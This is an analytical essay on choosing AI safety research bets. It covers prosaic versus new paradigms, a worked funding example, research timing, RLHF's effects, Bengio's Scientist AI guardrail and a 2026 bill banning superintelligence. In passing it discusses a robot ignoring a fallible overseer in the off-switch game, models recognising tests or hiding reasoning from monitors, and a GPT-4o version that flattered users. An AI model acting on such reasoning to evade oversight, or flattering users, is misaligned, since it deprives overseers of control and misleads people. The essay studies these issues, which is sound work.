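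He also thought that not knowing the details mattered less than people supposed. The alignment proposals of the time didn't depend much on the network design or the training algorithm. Where details did matter, a researcher could assume the most likely version. If that version has probability $p$, knowing the answer in advance would make her work at most $1/p$ times as valuable on average. At $p=0.7$ this is a factor of about 1.4, and at $p=0.1$ it is 10. A researcher who assumes the wrong version may still achieve nothing, so a field has reason to cover several versions, even if each researcher works on only one.

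Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. If researchers could show that this one had none, it would be useful to know early, because developers would have a strong reason to coordinate or try another approach. He has been right about the path so far, since the leading systems of 2026 still rely on neural networks and large amounts of computing power.

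Google DeepMind made a similar bet in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It found it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so it concentrated on "anytime" measures that developers could quickly add to their existing systems. This focus only makes sense if future systems resemble today's. DeepMind therefore assumed that the current paradigm of learning and search would continue, with more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms.

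DeepMind considered two ways this could be wrong. The first was that progress might stall before AI became dangerous. DeepMind answered that computing, data and efficiency had driven past gains, that all three could plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for another five years, and that this growth should keep producing new abilities. The second was that a new paradigm might replace the current one. Against this, DeepMind cited lock-in and the absence of any rival close to competing.

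If AI progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but the danger it was meant to prevent would also be less pressing. If a new paradigm took over, the danger would remain, and many of the plans for addressing it would no longer fit.

DeepMind defined the paradigm so broadly that particular safeguards can also fail while it continues. A model that reasons without words, for example, would still belong to it. DeepMind put off work on "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons after training, partly because the design of current networks limits long sequential reasoning to allow fast parallel training. A new architecture could remove that limit within deep learning. DeepMind's defences against misuse also assume that dangerous abilities will come from a few large developers. If they came from combining many easily copied parts, as in Drexler's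 picture of AI services, a safeguard on one part would achieve little, since a criminal could rebuild that part without it.

### Theories for any design, and plans for a different one

The appeal of a general theory is that it might survive such changes. A good example is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley analysed in 2016. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the person knows which is true and stops a harmful action, the robot's options are worth

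$$\text{act}=6-4=2,\qquad \text{switch off}=0,\qquad \text{let the person decide}=6.$$

The robot therefore does best by leaving a person able to switch it off, provided that it wants what the person wants and is unsure what that is. This holds whether the robot is a neural network or a kind of system not yet invented.

That condition is the weak point, because a robot that becomes certain the action is good gains nothing by asking, and if the person often makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring that person. Nobody knows how to train a network that reliably has the right kind of uncertainty. Similarly, much of the theory of agents describes what would follow if a system had a certain structure, but not how to build such a system.

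MIRI, the institute most associated with such theory, also prepared for the possibility that Christiano was right. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents a research agenda for future systems that resemble present-day machine learning. In the agenda, Jessica Taylor and her co-authors (2016) required solutions to work on systems far more capable than those that existed then. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system being unaware of a discoverable fact or unable to think of a particular strategy.

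Reading a model's written reasoning fails this requirement because it works only while the model can't do the same reasoning unseen. Any behavioural test that a model could recognise also fails. These methods may still be worth using for several years, but Taylor's criterion helps identify safeguards that greater capability alone would defeat, and applying it doesn't require a complete theory of agents.

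The main practical objection to the theory is that it may take too long to develop. DeepMind regards the theory as a worthwhile long-term bet but leaves it out of its main plan. MIRI itself became pessimistic that its technical research would produce results soon enough, and in 2024 it shifted its main effort to persuading governments and the public.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, is preparing for a different design because he expects that powerful AI may learn roughly the way a brain does. In his account, most of the brain is a learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. It learns what is good or bad from drives such as pain, hunger and the pleasure of being liked, which come from a smaller "steering" system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A company that copied only the learning system would have to write the drives itself, and might build a very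 capable machine without the instincts that make most people care about each other.

Byrnes therefore studies how the steering system produces those instincts, and he would prefer neuroscientists to understand it before they understand the learning system. Much of what developers know about language models would help little with brain-like AI, which would not get its habits from predicting human text. He also thinks such AI could need much less computing power than today's models and could go from unimpressive to superhuman quickly. If so, people would have little chance to learn from weaker versions and would have to do nearly all the useful preparation beforehand.

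The obvious risk of safety research on brain-like AI is that no one will ever build such AI. Language models have kept improving, which makes it less likely that dangerous AI will require a new design. But few people work on brain-like AI, so its early questions may take less effort to answer than the next question about language models.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a funder is choosing between three research programmes: monitoring models' written reasoning, interpretability (working out what a network is doing from its internal activity), and developing the general theory of agents. The funder thinks the most dangerous systems have a 70% chance of coming from the present path, a 20% chance of being similar models with unreadable reasoning, and a 10% chance of coming from a new paradigm.

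All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows how many percentage points each programme would cut from the risk of catastrophe on each path.

| Programme | Present path (0.7) | Unreadable reasoning (0.2) | New paradigm (0.1) | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring reasoning | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| General theory | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |

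The expected cut is the sum of the entries, each weighted by the probability of its path. For interpretability, it is $0.7\times3+0.2\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$. Monitoring has a much larger expected cut, even though it achieves nothing on two of the three paths.

To see how much this depends on the forecast, let the present path have probability $p$ and let the other two paths share the rest in the same 2:1 ratio. Monitoring beats interpretability when

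$$6p>3p+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-p)\times3+\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)\times1,$$

which simplifies to $p>7/16$, or about 0.44. If the new paradigm stayed at 0.1 and only unreadable reasoning became more likely, the change would come at about 0.47. The funder could therefore be quite wrong about the path and still choose correctly. General theory beats interpretability only if the new paradigm is more likely than not.

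Estimating the value of work on brain-like AI requires a further assumption, because a new paradigm could take many forms. If brain-like designs account for half of the 0.1 probability of a new paradigm, and a project would cut the risk from those designs by 10 points, its expected cut is $0.05\times10=0.5$ points.

These figures might suggest putting all the money into monitoring, but a tenth team in the same field usually achieves less than the first. Suppose the table describes the first team in each field, every further team achieves half as much as the one before, and the cuts add up. Five monitoring teams would cut the expected risk by about 8.1 points. Two teams on monitoring, two on interpretability and one on theory would cut it by

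$$(4.2+2.1)+(2.8+1.4)+1.2=11.7.$$

The mixed portfolio also reduces the risk on every path. If reasoning becomes unreadable, the five monitoring teams achieve nothing, but the mixed portfolio still cuts the risk by 5.5 points.

The size of the original risk also matters. Ngo pointed out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a 10 per cent cut in a 50 per cent risk removes 5 percentage points, whereas a 90 per cent cut in a 5 per cent risk removes only 4.5. He used this to argue that technical researchers should focus on unified agents rather than on Drexler's services, because he thought services were less likely to cause a catastrophe and guessed that Drexler agreed. He allowed an exception if work on services turned out to be much more tractable, and said he was less confident in this argument than in his others.

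His comparison assumes that both kinds of system will exist. If only one will, the probability of each matters too. With a 0.7 chance of services and a 0.3 chance of agents, the work on services removes an expected $0.7\times4.5=3.15$ points and the work on agents $0.3\times5=1.5$. A funder therefore has to estimate how likely each path is, how dangerous it would be and how much difference research could make. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano similarly describes the value of alignment work as the share of the expected future that people would lose by getting alignment wrong, multiplied by how much extra effort changes that share.

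### When to do the work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asks when an hour of work does the most good. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

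He gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work early:

- **Course setting:** if a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement:** skills, influence and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that people can't do at the same time, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth.

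Ord was least certain about serial depth. He recommended that people spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks afterwards. He accepted some early research, for instance to find out whether a risk was credible or to win academic respect for the subject. In the survey he relied on, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050.

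Two years later, Christiano gave a reason to hurry that Ord had left out. He guessed that an hour of alignment research would matter perhaps ten times more if advanced AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. If the chance of early arrival is 20 per cent, the early case contributes $0.2\times10=2$ units of expected value and the late case $0.8\times1=0.8$. More than 70 per cent of the value comes from the less likely case, so a researcher should mostly plan for it.

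The decade Ord had in mind is over. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when researchers can experiment on very capable systems, but it still applies to research on a new paradigm, whose details nobody knows.

Lead time affects both how much a programme can reduce risk and when it should begin. Suppose the general theory in the example takes ten years to develop. Dangerous systems would arrive in five years on the present path or with unreadable reasoning, and in twelve years with a new paradigm. The theory would be too late for the five-year cases, so its expected cut would fall from 1.2 points to 0.3. But it would have to start within two years to be ready for the new paradigm. A monitoring tool that takes six months to build can wait much longer, although its expected cut is far larger. Comparing programmes only by their expected cuts would not show which ones need to start first.

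### How one safety method changed the path

The table also omits the possibility that research can change which path people take. Learning from human feedback is the clearest case. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks that people could judge but couldn't easily define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short clips, which took people less than an hour to make.

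This was partly a safety project. Hand-written rewards had produced agents like the boat that circled a lagoon, and several people who had worked on Amodei and colleagues' list of safety problems, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, wanted something better. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Daniel Filan (2021). OpenAI applied the method to continuing stories, then to writing summaries, and by early 2022 to following instructions in general. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

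Critics, including some safety researchers, consider this a serious mistake. They think human feedback turned an erratic text predictor into a product anyone could use, which brought in money and started a race that left less time to solve the harder problems. They also think the method made models look safer than they were, since it rewards whatever raters like. OpenAI later released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, which showed how badly rewarding approval can go wrong.

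Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that learning from human judgements was a simple idea that others would soon have developed anyway, and that researchers needed a working version to study its failures and move on to better methods. He also thought that if researchers had withheld it, models would have kept getting more capable while people underestimated them, and progress would have been more abrupt once somebody found out how to make them useful.

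Christiano is probably right that the delay would have been short, because developers can make a fairly usable chatbot by training it only on example conversations. But the critics' argument doesn't require a long delay. If delaying ChatGPT by a year had given safety researchers another year before the race began, that might have been worth more than the method's direct benefits, though there is no way to test this. Christiano's argument about abrupt progress also depends on developers making good use of their experience with weaker models, which they have only partly done.

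A funder could include such effects in the example by asking how each programme changes the probabilities at the top of the table. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent on the present path and 20 per cent if reasoning becomes unreadable. If good monitoring tools led companies to keep reasoning readable, shifting 0.1 of the probability from the riskier path to the safer one, they would reduce the risk by another percentage point. A programme could also make the riskier path more likely, and its entry would then be negative.

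### Speeding up protection

Some people want to change the path deliberately. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In *AI alignment topics*, a notice about research funding, Christiano adopted a version of this as a criterion for support. He called it "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general.

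That criterion may not be strict enough. Suppose that, at the current pace, a necessary protection will take 6 years and the danger will arrive in 5. If new research makes progress on protection $s$ times as fast and progress towards the danger $d$ times as fast, the protection arrives first only when

$$\frac{6}{s}<\frac{5}{d},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s}{d}>1.2.$$

Research that speeds up protection by 20 per cent and danger by 10 per cent meets Christiano's criterion, but the protection still arrives about six months after the danger, and everyone has less time in total. If the research instead speeds up protection by 50 per cent and danger by 10 per cent, the protection arrives about six months before the danger.

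This strategy works only if people can tell in advance which research is protective and someone uses the protection once it exists. Critics doubt the first condition most. A better understanding of neural networks may help engineers make them more capable, and a program that finds software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Using AI to do safety research may not help it gain on capabilities research. DeepMind expects AI to speed up tasks common to both, such as writing experiments and creating datasets, so both would probably accelerate at similar rates in the near term.

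*Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, an essay on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, points out that many impressive AI systems, such as those that predict protein structures or drive cars, have very little to do with large language models. Slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore affect only one branch of AI. The essay presents this as reassurance that society would lose little, but it also means that slowing these companies would not stop someone from pursuing a dangerous design in another branch.

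### Acting too early or too late

Any attempt to steer a technology runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021, long after doctors had established how much harm lead does to children.

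DeepMind calls the early half of this problem the "evidence dilemma". For most risks, it prefers to release a technology in stages, see what goes wrong and then respond, because premature rules can do more harm than good. It cites the deregulation of US airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But that approach is unacceptable when the first failure could be a catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation. As a compromise, DeepMind prepares now for severe risks it can foresee and postpones work on more speculative ones until there is more evidence.

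Collingridge advised preferring reversible choices. In AI policy, this favours Europe's computing threshold over California's, which is harder to correct. A developer could follow the same advice by maintaining models with readable reasoning after a less readable design becomes available, so that it can go back to them.

Choosing the reversible option works only if that option is practical and the warning comes before the damage is permanent. Yudkowsky would say the second condition fails for superintelligence, since nobody can reverse a decision after losing control. Others think Collingridge overstated the difficulty of late control, because governments eventually banned leaded petrol. The ban shows that late control is possible, but few people would accept such a long wait for a remedy to dangerous AI.

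### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks developers should build a different kind of system while they still can. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to questions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

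Scientist AI could help people do research, and it could also act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Before an agent carried out an action, the system would estimate the chance of harm, averaging over all the theories that fit the evidence. Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent chance of being right and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while another has a 10 per cent chance of being right and implies a 30 per cent chance. Then

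$$P(\text{harm})=0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.3\approx0.031.$$

With a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that used only the theory it rated most probable would allow it.

Bengio's guardrail would succeed only if it could predict harm about as well as the agent could plan it, if training for accurate prediction left the system without goals, and if companies accepted the cost and delay of consulting it. The lock-in of deep learning is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because Bengio's design also uses neural networks and could run on the same chips.

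The standard criticism, which Gwern made of tool AIs in general, is that people will build agents anyway because agents will be more useful. A user could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying it out. Bengio's proposal to use the system as a guardrail partly answers this criticism, since it assumes that agents will exist. But the guardrail protects only against agents whose owners install it, so it would probably need legal backing.

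### The bill to ban precursor traits

A bill from September 2026 would go much further than requiring guardrails. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) and unveiled it on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes systems that people could easily modify to reach human performance. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

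The most unusual part is a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Because the ban concerns what a system can do, a developer couldn't avoid it by training with less computing power, as it could with the thresholds in state law. The ban would also apply, at least on paper, to a brain-like system or any other new design.

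Such a ban works only if the traits identify dangerous systems, inspectors can detect those traits, and developers abroad don't keep building the banned systems. Del Schlangen disputes the first condition in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The listed traits include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

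He seems right about this, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now does, though the sponsors may not see it as a flaw. They want to stop advanced development for a time anyway, and according to their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company could in principle keep a model after removing the dangerous capability, but this may be impossible in practice. DeepMind reports that complete removal has so far proved technically elusive and may also damage useful abilities. It is hard to imagine a model that writes excellent software but can't help with AI research.

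Detection would also be difficult, because a model may recognise the inspectors' tests, and the inspectors may never notice a small group with an efficient new method.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls. Casar replied to those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. President Trump, however, described superintelligence that week as a race the United States had to win. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach".

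Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill, but says it is unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill also appeals to people who think every path to superintelligence is equally dangerous, since they see little point in choosing a safer one and would rather nobody got there.

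In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which he hoped might attract some Republicans. The larger bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would have to define where ordinary research with AI tools ends and self-improvement begins. Anthropic's engineers, who use one version of Claude to help build the next, have been moving gradually from ordinary research towards self-improvement.
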